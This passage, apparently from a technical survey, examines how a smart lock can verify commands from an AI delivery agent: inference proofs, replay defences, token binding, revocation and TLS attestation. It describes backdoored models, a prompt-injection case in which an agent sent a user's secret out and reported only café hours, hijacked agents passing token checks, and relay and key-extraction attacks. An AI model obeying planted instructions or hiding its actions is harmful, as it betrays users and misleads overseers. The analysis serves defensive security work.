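The rows aren't strictly comparable. The GPT-2 tests used an ordinary processor with 32 threads, and *zkLLMPoT* is mainly about proving how a company trained a model, so its times cover only the operations in its proof. Even so, the fall from 803 to 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model suggests rapid progress. The driver would still wait more than two minutes for one call to a model far smaller than the ones companies now sell. An agent may call its model several times per delivery.

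*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster scheme. The provider commits to a record of the entire computation in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the values along a path through the network for the customer to check. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM. Each check covers only a small part of the computation, so the scheme works better as a spot check than as proof of one particular command. Each proof is also about 3.4 megabytes, which is a lot to send to a battery-powered lock.

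### What a matching hash leaves open

Even if the lock receives perfect evidence that the approved weights produced the command, somebody may have corrupted those weights before anyone approved them. Miao and colleagues warn that malicious fine-tuning, in which somebody trains a model further to make it cause harm, can give the model a backdoor. The finished model would still have a valid hash, and a phrase on a delivery note might be enough to activate the backdoor.

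A model without a backdoor can also do the wrong thing. Shiina and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent in the kind of protected environment that attestation is meant to verify. A user asked the agent to keep a made-up secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the secret to an outside address. The agent sent it and reported only the opening hours to the user. Otsuka and colleagues also point out that the same weights can give different outputs for the same input.

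One response is to certify a model's behaviour as well as its identity. In *Attestable Audit*, an auditing program in protected hardware runs a benchmark, for instance of resistance to prompt injection, on the model's secret weights. It then issues a certificate that links the weights' hash to the scores. The pharmacist could accept any model above a stated score instead of approving every new version. A low score would expose a model that is generally easy to hijack, but the audit would probably miss a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the benchmark.

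### Does the lock need to know?

Supporters of attestation want the evidence to name the model, as it does in Omega and *KNOX*, because a courier could switch to a cheaper model without telling anyone, and that model may be easier for strangers to hijack. Others want the lock to check every command, and argue that it can then ignore which model is behind them. In the AuthGuard-R trials, one planner followed planted instructions far more often than the other, but the gate rejected every unauthorized action from both.

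That reply is convincing for commands outside the signed mission, so the dispute is about harmful commands inside it. Suppose someone sends a false dispatch message saying the driver has arrived. A strong model might look up the van's location first and open the door for 1 such message in 100, while a cheap model might open it for 30 in 100. The pharmacist would then have good reason to insist on the strong model. If the two rates were close, or a badge reader stopped nearly all of these openings, knowing which model sent the command would add little. The AuthGuard-R trials didn't measure this.

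The case for naming the model also depends on how often the suppliers that couriers use substitute one model for another. The best figures come from a few resellers and from Llama services in 2024. The case depends, too, on whether a model's certified score still holds once the courier adds its own instructions and tools. If it doesn't, the pharmacist can identify the model from the hash but can't learn much about the risk.

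Even if the model matters, the lock is a poor place to check it, because somebody would have to update the lock's list of approved hashes with every new model version. The pharmacy's authorization server could hold that list instead and refuse to issue a token to an agent running the wrong model. Until model companies supply evidence of which model is running, a courier that buys model access through a relay can at least audit the relay regularly for a few cents.

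## Can stolen or expired permissions be used again?

They can, unless the lock checks more than a token's signature and expiry time. At the storeroom, this could happen in four ways:

- Somebody records the agent's 14:03 command and sends it again at 14:08.
- A thief copies the agent's access token and uses it from another machine.
- The agent uses its own token for something the pharmacist didn't intend, such as a second opening.
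- The pharmacist cancels the delivery at 14:01, and the agent opens the door at 14:05 anyway.

Each needs its own defence, and a lock that handles one well may be helpless against another.

### A recorded command

The most reliable defence against replaying a recorded command is for the lock to send a fresh nonce (a number used only once), which the agent signs together with the command. The lock deletes the nonce once it has acted on the command, so a recording won't work later. This requires an extra exchange of messages before each command.

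A counter avoids that exchange. The agent puts a higher number in each signed command, and the lock rejects any command whose number isn't higher than the last one it accepted. The lock stores only one number per agent, but it will reject a genuine command that arrives after a higher-numbered one.

Alternatively, the agent can give each command a random identifier, which the lock stores until the command is too old to accept. If the lock accepts commands up to five minutes old and receives at most one a second, it has to store up to 300 identifiers. Storing them as 32-byte hashes takes 9.6 kilobytes.

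A restart can erase these records. If the lock keeps identifiers only in working memory, a thief can cut the power at 14:04 and replay the 14:03 command when the lock comes back on. A counter that restarts at zero is worse, because the lock will again accept every old command that has no expiry time. The lock can prevent this by saving its records to permanent memory before it moves the bolt, or by requiring a fresh nonce after every restart. The nonce works only if the lock's random number generator doesn't repeat earlier values when it starts up.

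None of these methods detects a command that somebody intercepts and delivers late, because the lock has never received it before. Only a short validity period limits how late the command can arrive and still work.

### A stolen token

An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who has it. In August 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group described a large theft of OAuth tokens for Drift, an AI chat agent that companies connect to their customer records in Salesforce. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export data from many companies' accounts, then searched it for passwords and cloud keys. Salesforce and Drift's owner, Salesloft, revoked the tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known use.

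In *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization*, Kumar (2026) considers bearer tokens especially risky for agents because they may pass data through tools, logs and prompts. He proposes requiring every agent's token to be tied to a key.

One way to do this is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which the IETF published as RFC 9449 in 2023. When the agent requests a token, it proves that it holds a private key, and the authorization server puts a hash of the matching public key in the token. The agent then sends a small signed proof with every command. For the 14:03 command, the proof might contain these fields:

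| Field | Value | What the lock checks |
|---|---|---|
| jwk | the agent's public key | It verifies the proof's signature, and its hash matches the one in the token |
| htm | POST | The request uses this method |
| htu | storeroom.pharmacy.example/unlock | The request came to this address |
| iat | 14:03:07 | The proof is at most seconds or minutes old |
| jti | a random identifier | The lock hasn't seen it before |
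| ath | the token's hash | It matches the token in the request |
| nonce | a value from the lock | The lock issued it recently |

Suppose a thief finds the token in a log at 14:04. If the thief sends it without a proof, a lock that supports DPoP has to refuse, although an older lock that ignores the key hash would probably open. If the thief signs a proof with a new key, the signature will be valid, but the new key's hash won't match the hash in the token. If the thief puts the agent's public key in the proof instead, the signature check will fail, because the thief doesn't have the private key.

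If a thief copies the agent's whole request, including the proof, the copy has the right key hash and signature. The lock still rejects the copy because it has already recorded the proof's identifier. RFC 9449 makes storing identifiers optional, and a lock that doesn't store them accepts the copy until the proof is too old or its nonce expires.

The next table compares both thieves with an agent that has read the false message about a driver waiting at the door:

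| Check | Thief with the token and a new key | Thief with a copied request | Hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token covers this door and time | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The proof's signature is valid | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The method and address match | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The time and nonce are recent | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The identifier is new | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| The token's hash matches | Pass | Pass | Pass |
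| The key matches the token | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |

An attacker who hijacks an agent doesn't need to steal its key or permissions. The agent passes every check because its own program signs a new proof, with the right key, for the command the attacker wants. RFC 9449 describes a similar problem with malicious code inside a client, which can't copy a protected key but can keep making proofs while the client is online.

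Such code can also prepare proofs in advance. An intruder who controls the courier's server at 13:55 could sign proofs dated 14:05 and take them along with the token. The lock's nonce prevents this because the intruder can't predict it. According to the standard, without a nonce the sender proves only that it has a proof, not that it has the key.

Like the WIMSE proof token, DPoP doesn't sign the body of the request or anything after a question mark in the address. A lock should therefore use separate addresses for "lock" and "unlock".

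RFC 8705 offers an alternative based on mutual TLS. As Kumar describes it, the token contains a hash of the agent's certificate, and the lock checks that hash against the certificate the agent presents in the TLS handshake. A thief with only the token can't complete a handshake as the agent. The agent doesn't need to sign a separate proof for each command, and TLS protects the whole message, including the body. But the lock can't check the certificate this way if the agent's TLS connection ends at the manufacturer's cloud instead of at the lock. The agent also needs a new token whenever it renews its certificate, which could be several times a day if certificates are short-lived.

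### The right token for the wrong act

Suppose the agent opens the storeroom for delivery 4471 at 14:03 and uses the same token at 14:07 for a different delivery. The token and key are both genuine, so the lock must also check which act the permission was for.

Kasselman and colleagues propose that a service's internal programs use transaction tokens, which record this. The IETF's *Txn-Tokens* (2026) defines them as short-lived signed records that fix who is acting and certain details of the request, which here could be the storeroom and delivery 4471. Every later program in the chain checks the token before acting. An earlier version, *Txn-Tokens* (2025), says this stops those programs from altering the details or making calls when nobody has started a transaction.

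These tokens work within one trust domain, so the courier can't issue one that the pharmacy's systems will automatically accept. The IETF's *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026) extends the format to agents acting alone or for somebody else. A token's details are fixed, but a program that receives one for the storeroom could still present it twice before it expires, unless the lock records the first use.

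*AGENTCAP* adds a call budget. A policy program issues a signed token for one action on one resource, and a gateway checks the remaining budget before forwarding each call. The sample policy for sending money allows one call within 30 seconds. If an agent delegates the permission, the new token has to satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

where a is the action, r the resource, b the budget, e the expiry time and d the number of further delegations allowed. The primed values belong to the new token. Because d falls at every step, a permission that starts with d = 3 can pass through at most three delegations. The gateway checks the whole chain, so revoking any token in it also disables those below.

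These inequalities limit each subagent separately. An agent with a budget of one opening could delegate one opening to each of three subagents, and all three tokens would satisfy the inequalities. To limit the total to one, the gateway has to count openings across the whole chain.

*AGENTCAP* also lowers an agent's trust score after each refusal or other anomaly. The score starts at 0.8 and drops by 30% each time, so three refusals reduce it to 0.274, below the 0.3 threshold at which the agent loses all its permissions. Each normal call closes only 1% of the gap to a perfect score, so an agent needs 79 normal calls to recover from one refusal. The penalty slows an attacker looking for gaps in the policy, but it could also let an attacker disable the courier's agent by planting text that makes it send three forbidden commands.

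The researchers tested the system on two sets of prompt injection attacks, with 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent:

| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded without AGENTCAP | With AGENTCAP |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% |

When nobody was attacking, the agents completed 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points fewer tasks with the system than without it. The researchers ran each test once and didn't try attackers who adapt to the defence. They also wrote the policies by hand, and some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o used values that those policies didn't protect.

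The call budget probably contributed little to these results. In a smaller trial, the full system blocked all three malicious calls, while a version with only expiry times and budgets let through eight calls before the budget ran out. A budget limits how many times an agent can act, but it can't distinguish the pharmacist's delivery from the thief's. The full system also checks where important values came from, such as the recipient of a payment.

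### A permission the pharmacist has withdrawn

If the pharmacist cancels at 14:01 and the lock checks only the token's expiry time, the token still works until 14:10. Those nine minutes may be tolerable, but a courier with a standing contract might have a token that lasts all day.

Before opening, the lock can check the token with the authorization server, a step OAuth calls introspection. The server replies that the token is active or inactive, and can include the hash of the key tied to it. This gives the lock the token's current status, but the door stays shut if the server is unreachable. The server also receives information about every visit.

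With a revocation list, the lock doesn't have to query the authorization server each time. *RFC 9770*, a 2025 standard for small devices by Tiloca, Palombini and colleagues, has the server keep hashes of revoked tokens that haven't expired. The lock can fetch the entries that concern it or subscribe to changes. When the pharmacist cancels, the server adds the token's hash and notifies the lock, which refuses that token from then on. The server removes the hash when the token expires, which keeps the list short.

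The courier could also use the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework to send the pharmacy's server a signed notice that it has ended an agent's session or replaced the agent's credential. The server would still have to pass that information to the lock.

Ignoring the time needed to move the bolt, a withdrawn permission stays usable for at most

min(L, I + δ)

where L is the token's remaining lifetime, I is the interval between the lock's checks, and δ is the time the news takes to arrive. The table applies this to a token the pharmacist withdraws just after the server issues it:

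| Arrangement | Longest use after withdrawal |
|---|---|
| 15-minute token, no status checks | 15 minutes |
| 1-hour token, no status checks | 1 hour |
| 8-hour token, lock fetches the list every 5 minutes, 2-second delay | 5 minutes 2 seconds |
| 8-hour token, server notifies the lock in 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 8-hour token, same notices, lock loses its connection | 8 hours |

*Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) recommends that a permission last 15 minutes and sets a maximum of 1 hour. It would also require a server to cancel a permission within one second and everything delegated from it within five. This is feasible in Sweeney's design because a delegation server, not the agent, holds the credential that the device accepts. The server makes each call on the agent's behalf, so cancelling the permission there is enough. However, no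 agent can reach the device while that server is down. Sweeney reports no measurements.

The damage also depends on how quickly the agent can act. A lock that can open every ten seconds could open 90 times in 15 minutes. A limit of one opening would prevent the repeats, and the lock can enforce it without a network connection.

Revoking a token may leave earlier commands waiting to run. Suppose the agent asks the lock's cloud service at 13:50 to open the door at 14:05. The service checks the token when it accepts the request, the pharmacist revokes the token at 14:00, and the door still opens at 14:05. Zhou and Zhang warn that delayed operations can run after their approval has ended.

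*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a two-step remedy. The authorization server first retires the old permission, so that nobody can issue anything new under it. Then every service that could still carry out an action installs a "fence", a last-moment check that rejects work begun under the retired permission. The services also account for messages in transit between them. If a service can't determine what happened to a message, the pharmacist receives the result "indeterminate" instead of a false assurance that everything has stopped.

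In Zhu and Wang's tests, a scheduled action went ahead in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that retired the permission without a fence. It did not go ahead in any of the four runs with a fence, including one after a restart. These were small software tests with no outside services. The storeroom lock can act as the fence if it checks the permission just before moving the bolt, regardless of what the cloud service checked earlier.

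### Withdrawing one delegation among several

Suppose the courier's dispatch agent and the pharmacy's stock agent have each authorized the same van tracker to open the storeroom. The pharmacist then withdraws the dispatch agent's delegation to the tracker. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, argue that the tracker should keep its access if the stock agent's delegation was sufficient by itself. They treat delegations as arrows in a graph G and define the agents that lose access when someone withdraws arrow e as

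T(e) = reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ {e})

Here reach(G) is the set of agents connected to a trusted starting point, such as the pharmacist, by a chain of valid delegations. The formula therefore gives the agents that were connected only by chains that included the withdrawn delegation.

Liu and colleagues compared this rule with simpler ones on 500 runs of test workflows in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. A rule that cancels everything below the withdrawn arrow wrongly removed the shared agent's access in all 320 cases where the agent had another valid source of access. A rule that covers only one organisation's agents missed at least one affected agent in all 880 cases where the withdrawal should have affected another organisation. VERA's rule was right every time because the test used it to define the right answer. The workflows were also artificial, so the counts don't show how common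 these mistakes are in practice.

Even the correct rule can fail if a program applies it to one withdrawal at a time. Suppose the pharmacist withdraws both delegations to the van tracker together. A program that checks each withdrawal separately treats the other delegation as still valid, so it leaves the tracker's access in place. In about 21% of the combinations tested on randomly generated graphs, this shortcut left access in place for at least one agent that should have lost it.

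The records can also grow quickly. According to *ResidualAuth* (2026), N agents below one owner can have N² possible delegations of a single permission, or 2,500 for 50 agents. An authorization server can easily manage that many, but a lock should receive only the result of the server's check. The pharmacist also needs to see which delegations still give the tracker access. Otherwise, the tracker may open the door after everyone believes it has lost access.

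### A lock without a clock or a connection

A lock without an accurate clock can't tell whether a token that expires at 14:10 is still valid. The IETF's RFC 9200, a version of OAuth for small devices, lets the server that issues the token specify a duration instead. A token whose "exi" field is 600 expires 600 seconds after the lock first receives it, so the lock needs only a timer.

The agent decides when the timer starts, so it can save a token for later use. If the server issues a 10-minute token at 13:55 and the agent holds it back until 22:00, the token works until 22:10. To limit this, the server numbers these tokens, and the lock stores the highest number that has expired and rejects any token with a lower one. Once token 58 has expired, a held-back token 57 no longer works. This can also shut out an honest courier who hasn't yet used an older token. A restart may erase the timers,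 so RFC 9200 suggests saving them regularly to permanent memory.

A nonce can limit the delay if the agent has a connection and the lock doesn't. The lock gives the agent a nonce, and the agent sends it to the authorization server, which puts it in the token. The lock can then check the nonce to confirm that the server issued the token after the lock created the nonce. If the lock accepts the nonce for two minutes and the token then lasts ten, the permission ends at most twelve minutes after the lock created the nonce. If the pharmacist cancels the permission during those minutes, the cancellation may still not reach the lock.

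*Raytime* (Amsüss, 2024) covers a harder case, in which neither side has a connection and the device has lost track of time in a power cut. The example is a scientific instrument in a remote valley that students visit once a week. The instrument stores the latest time known to have passed, and advances it while running or when it receives a newer token. It rejects tokens that expired before that time and accepts the rest. Somebody with a five-day token could switch the instrument off and still use the token months later, but only for about 120 hours of the instrument's running time in total, and only until a visitor arrives with a token issued after those five days.

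Amsüss intends this only for devices whose owners would rather risk an expired permission than lose access. A store of controlled drugs should stay shut after a power cut until it can confirm the time or receive a fresh token, and the pharmacist can keep a metal key for emergencies.

A better protocol can't remove this trade-off. A lock that is cut off from the network can't distinguish a permission withdrawn an hour ago from a valid one. If the lock has to keep accepting existing tokens through an eight-hour network failure, a token withdrawn at the start can work for all eight hours. A pharmacy could accept that risk for the door to its parcel room, but require live confirmation from the authorization server before the controlled-drugs cabinet opens.

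## Can evidence about an agent's software be forged, borrowed or out of date?

Evidence about an agent's software can be forged, borrowed or out of date. Someone who opens up a server can extract the key that signs its attestation evidence and sign false reports. An impostor without that key may be able to pass off a genuine machine's report as its own. A report that was accurate when the processor measured the agent may be wrong by the time the device acts on the agent's command.

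### Reports signed with a stolen key

A verifier accepts a report because the processor signed it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted such keys from Intel servers that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier research had estimated about $170,000 for this kind of attack.

The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system. With these, the attacker observes the encrypted data passing between the processor and its memory. Current server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so the attacker can recognise a repeated value without decrypting it.

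The team could use a stolen key to sign any report for Intel's SGX or TDX, including one for an unprotected program. They also passed Nvidia's check while running work unprotected, by presenting evidence from a graphics processor in a different computer as their own. A dishonest host could use this method to fake evidence of which model it runs. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the team extracted a program's signing key from inside a protected virtual machine. This leak is serious, but AMD's processors sign evidence with a different key.

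Two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, broke SGX on older Intel servers with DDR4 memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice from 28 October, describes the new attack as an extension of WireTap to the DDR5 memory in newer machines. It adds that Intel still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), published the same day, says AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason.

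Both companies had documented this limit before the attack. They designed the protections for data centres where the operator guards the machines. But Chuang and colleagues point out that many customers use protected hardware because they don't want to trust the operator. One system they broke was BuilderNet, which is part of the Ethereum blockchain's infrastructure and handles millions of dollars each month. A dishonest BuilderNet operator could have traded on other people's pending transactions without being caught.

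A software update won't fix this. Intel told the researchers that it cannot use one to change the memory encryption on existing processors. Intel's older SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but it protected at most 512 megabytes, compared with a terabyte on servers. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers waiting for better hardware unrealistic.

A false report alone won't open the storeroom. Suppose a thief buys a used server, extracts its key and signs a report that the server runs version 4.2 of the courier's agent. The lock also requires a certificate in the agent's name, which the thief doesn't have. But if the courier's identity service issues that certificate to any machine with a good report, the thief can use the false report to get it. The service therefore needs to identify the machine before issuing a certificate.

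### Checking who keeps the machine

TEE Anchor adds that check. Every processor of the relevant types has a unique identifier, which appears in its evidence or in the manufacturer's certificate. The company that guards the machines signs a certificate for each identifier. During attestation, the verifier checks the evidence as usual, then compares the processor's identifier with the one in the company's certificate. The thief's server fails because no trusted company has signed its identifier. A key stolen from that server doesn't help, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that server's processor.

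In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took 5.2 milliseconds for Intel's TDX and 5.5 for SGX. It took less than 10 milliseconds for AMD's and Arm's equivalents, though the Arm test used an emulator because no production hardware was available. Registering a machine took about 6 to 7 milliseconds. A company that sells a server or suspects a break-in can revoke the certificate without waiting for the manufacturer.

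Several other schemes also establish who keeps a machine:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages it | The verifier has to trust that organisation's physical security |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel processors only |
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | AMD processors, and in practice cloud providers only |
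| Proof of Cloud | A group of organisations with a shared registry | Costly checks, such as members visiting the machine, and a majority vote |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a TPM | About 300 to 550 milliseconds per TPM report |

TEE Anchor is the easiest of these to adopt, but it assumes that nobody can physically attack a machine on the company's list. If an employee of the hosting company extracts a key from a listed server, false reports made with that key pass both checks.

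### Before, during or after the handshake

An attacker who can't forge a report may be able to borrow one. Whether this works depends on how the evidence is tied to the TLS connection, and much of the argument about that concerns timing. Sardar (2026), in *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation*, distinguishes three possibilities:

| When the machine signs the evidence | Advantage | Weakness |
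|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | TLS stays unchanged, and the machine can reuse the evidence | The machine may have changed before the connection opens |
| During the handshake | The connection doesn't open until the evidence passes | The handshake is slower, and the evidence doesn't cover later changes |
| After the handshake | TLS stays unchanged, and the machine can repeat the process | Something has to hold back data until the evidence passes |

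Attestation during the handshake, also called early or intra-handshake attestation, seems the most natural choice for a lock, because a program that doesn't know about attestation can't accidentally send or obey a command too soon. With attestation after the handshake, it can. Paul Wouters raised this problem in the *SEAT* session at the IETF's 124th meeting, where he asked how to stop an application from using a connection before the attestation result arrives.

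### How an impostor borrows a report

Suppose the agent wants proof of the lock's firmware before it sends a token, and an impostor has copied the private key that the lock uses for TLS. A relay attack could go like this:

1. The agent tries to connect to the lock but reaches the impostor. It sends a nonce for the evidence.
2. The impostor opens a second connection, to the genuine lock, and sends it the same nonce.
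3. The genuine lock returns its certificate and fresh evidence, which contains the nonce and a hash of the lock's public key.
4. The impostor passes the certificate and evidence to the agent, and signs the first handshake with the copied key.
5. The agent finds that the evidence is genuine, that the nonce is its own, and that the key named in the evidence signed the handshake. It sends its access token and the command "unlock".
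6. The impostor reads both. It can use the token elsewhere if nothing ties the token to the agent's key, and it can tell the agent that the door has locked again when it hasn't.

The evidence came from the right lock, was seconds old and identified the right key, but it belonged to another connection. With ordinary TLS, a thief who copies the lock's key can impersonate the lock. Attestation was supposed to prevent this even when the key had been stolen, but in this design the thief can get past both TLS and attestation with the same key.

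A diversion attack redirects the connection to a different genuine machine with identical software measurements. Sakurai argues that this matters only if the attacker can physically attack the second machine, since otherwise the same approved software handles the data. That is reasonable for a cloud service but wrong for a lock, because locks on different doors can run the same firmware and a diverted command could reach the wrong one. The agent has to check the lock's name as well as its measurements.

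### The seven bindings

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, examined what designs put in the evidence to tie it to a connection. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. The model covers a server that proves its state to a client during the handshake. They tested seven bindings:

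| What the evidence contains | Where designers used it |
|---|---|
| The client's TLS nonce | |
| The client's attestation nonce | |
| An early exporter, a value that TLS can derive before the handshake is complete | |
| The server's public key | |
| The attestation nonce and the early exporter | |
| The attestation nonce and the server's public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Meta's AI and a Confidential Computing Consortium project |
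| The attestation nonce, the early exporter and the server's public key | An earlier IETF proposal |

None of the seven tied the evidence securely to the keys that encrypt the application's data. The researchers reported the problem to a vendor in October 2025, and it became CVE-2026-33697 in March 2026. It is rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity, the same as Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in a widely used TLS library.

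For the attack to work, the attacker must have obtained the private key that the protected program uses for TLS, as the impostor did in the example. The researchers don't assume physical access, because software can also leak a key or generate one that an attacker can guess. To show how a weak key could arise, they cite a fault in some AMD Zen 5 processors that returned numbers that weren't random enough while reporting success. They acknowledge that this doesn't demonstrate a break in any particular product.

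Their model doesn't cover a client that proves its state to a server, which is what the agent must do when a lock checks it. An intruder with the agent's private key could try the same relay in reverse. The intruder would also have to get the courier's genuine server to sign evidence containing the lock's nonce, perhaps by having the agent connect to the intruder.

The Confidential Computing Consortium's project declared its code vulnerable and archived it in July 2026, and the earlier IETF proposal was withdrawn a day later. In September, Privasys moved two of its products to attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues say Contrast and Meta's AI remain vulnerable.

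Their count of published security notices, several rated critical, overstates the case against early attestation. One critical notice concerns Cocos AI software that accepted evidence with an empty binding field, and another concerns Contrast policies that failed to detect some substituted software. Programmers could make either mistake no matter when the evidence arrives. The researchers also compare their score of 7.5 with lower scores for attacks on the hardware, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links. But TEE.fail, one of the hardware attacks, has no score because the manufacturers consider it out of scope, so the comparison doesn't show which attack is more dangerous.

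### The dispute in the SEAT group

Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, still defend attestation during the handshake, with a different binding. In simplified form, the evidence contains

B = KDF(H(ClientHello ‖ ServerHello), H(PK))

where H is the hash function, KDF is a function that derives one value from others, and PK is the public key of the machine that proves its state. The two hello messages contain fresh nonces and key-exchange values from both sides. The impostor's connection to the agent and its connection to the lock therefore produce different values of B, and the lock's evidence fails the agent's check.

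The impostor could make the values match by forwarding both hello messages unchanged. But then the agent and the genuine lock would share the encryption keys, and the impostor couldn't read anything.

Sardar and colleagues reply that the new binding still fails because it contains no secret that the two ends share. Anyone who sees the hello messages can compute B. Sheffer and colleagues say that B doesn't have to be secret, only unique to the connection and signed by the protected hardware. They argue that such a binding resists relays just as well as one derived from the finished handshake.

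The disagreement matters most when the TLS software runs outside the protected area. An intruder who controls that software can give the hardware the value of B for the impostor's connection and ask for a signature. Sheffer and colleagues require the hardware to check B against the public key whose private half it holds. This stops an impostor with a different key, but it may not stop the attack, in which the impostor has copied the lock's key, because their proposal assumes that the key never leaves the protected area.

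A secret binding doesn't clearly solve this, because an impostor knows the secrets of its own connections and could submit those for signature too. Whether the binding is public or secret, it is safer for the measured software to run the handshake and compute the binding itself. The revised binding isn't among the seven on the published list. Sheffer and colleagues also say their claim to preserve TLS's own security still needs formal validation.

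Both sides of the dispute support attestation after the handshake. The revised proposal includes ways to attest again on an open connection. TLS already lets a server ask a client to authenticate again, so the lock could ask the agent for new evidence. TLS has no equivalent way for a client to ask a server, and the proposal lists several possible solutions. Sheffer has also presented a separate protocol for attestation after the handshake. Ritz and colleagues recommend using early evidence to establish trust and later evidence to maintain it. Sardar objects that later attestation can do both, which makes early attestation unnecessary.

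The SEAT group hasn't chosen between the early and later attestation protocols. Of the 50 people at its March 2026 session, 7 said they had read the latest version of the early-attestation proposal and 19 said they hadn't, according to the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* minutes. Both protocols have new versions from September 2026, but the IETF still lists them as individual proposals. A lock manufacturer that wants to add attestation now has to choose one protocol or write code for both.

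### Attesting the current connection

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, describe TLSLatch, which stops the leaked-key relay without changing TLS or the application. It relies on the fact that each full TLS 1.3 handshake uses a new, temporary key pair. The server creates a private value y and sends the public value

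Y = g^y

A small program inside the protected virtual machine watches for the Y that the machine's TLS software sends and puts a hash of it in the evidence. On the client's computer, a second program lets the first handshake message through and holds back everything after it. It releases the rest only if the evidence is good and contains the hash of the Y that the client received.

An impostor with the server's long-term key can now either create its own Y or forward the genuine one. The protected machine won't produce evidence for the impostor's Y, and the impostor can't read traffic set up with the genuine Y because it doesn't know y. Y is public, so this design supports Sheffer and colleagues' claim that a binding needn't be secret. The design depends on the protected machine signing only values that its own TLS software produced.

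The holding program also resolves Wouters's question, because the application can't send data until the check finishes. With a 1-kilobyte request, the whole exchange took 6.09 milliseconds on Linux, 13.04 on Windows and 10.53 on macOS, which was 2.89 to 5.84 milliseconds longer than plain TLS. Creating the signed reports limited the server to about 270 requests a second, compared with roughly 3,100 for plain TLS. That limit would affect a busy cloud service but not a single lock.

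TLSLatch has a faster mode that checks connections in batches. It confirmed the oldest connection in each batch after 4.4 to 4.7 seconds on average. That delay may be acceptable for some cloud services, but the storeroom door would open before the check finished.

Gu and colleagues assume that nobody can forge evidence, that the temporary private value stays inside the protected machine, and that the client's program blocks the connection if a check fails. TEE.fail contradicts the first assumption. The tests used protected virtual machines on Hygon processors, and if both sides attest, each side needs such a machine. An ordinary lock doesn't have one, so the pharmacy would have to adapt the design or run it on a server that decides for the lock.

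Sakurai argues that TEE Anchor also stops relays, because it confirms that the machine is somewhere an attacker can't reach to extract its keys. That holds only if physical attacks are the only way keys leak. If poor random numbers or a software bug reveals the long-term key, the relay still works even when the machine is in a guarded building. TLSLatch handles that case but assumes that reports aren't forged. TEE Anchor handles forged reports, so a cautious operator would want both.

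### The gap between measuring and acting

Evidence can be genuine and belong to the right connection but no longer be true. At the storeroom, the relevant times might be these:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:00:00 | The courier's server starts the approved agent and measures its program |
| 12:00:00 | An intruder exploits a bug and takes control of the running program |
| 14:03:00 | The lock sends a nonce, and the server signs evidence containing it |
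| 14:03:01 | A verifier approves the evidence |
| 14:03:02 | The lock moves its bolt |

The nonce shows that the signature is new, but the signed measurement is six hours old. The intruder changed the program in memory without loading a new file, so the measurement still matches. Ritz and colleagues warn that evidence describes the state when the machine collected the information, which may be earlier than the signature. According to the early-attestation proposal's slides for the IETF's March meeting, complete freshness would require the protected hardware to measure again, which is outside the group's work.

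Repeated attestation helps with changes that a new measurement can detect. Suppose the lock checks every I seconds, and an intruder takes over at a random moment and sends "unlock" s seconds later. The chance that a check falls between the two is

min(1, s/I)

If the lock checks every five minutes and the intruder needs ten seconds, the chance of catching the intruder is about 3%. An intruder who can see when the checks happen can act just after one and avoid detection.

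Asking for evidence before every command removes most of that window. The remaining delay depends on the hardware. Sardar reports Markus Rudy's measurements on Contrast, where setting up TLS and producing evidence took a median of 140 milliseconds with AMD's SEV-SNP and 1,020 with Intel's TDX. Checking the TDX evidence took another 340 milliseconds, for a total of about 1.4 seconds. Sardar calls these results preliminary, and Rudy thought storing some of the verifier's data locally could make checking faster. The protected machine in the TLSLatch tests produced a report in 3.4 milliseconds, so attestation doesn't inherently take more than a second.

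The agent can change after it signs the evidence and before the lock acts, however short the delay. TLSLatch doesn't narrow this gap on a long connection, because every later request relies on the first check. An agent that connects at 08:00 and sends "unlock" at 14:03 would have to open a new connection to provide new evidence.

Ritz and colleagues also point out that a check that fails after data has been sent can't protect that data. A later check can't undo the opening of a door either, so a lock needs the evidence before it opens the door. The limits on what the agent may do have to protect against changes that the evidence doesn't show.

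### Which attackers attestation still stops

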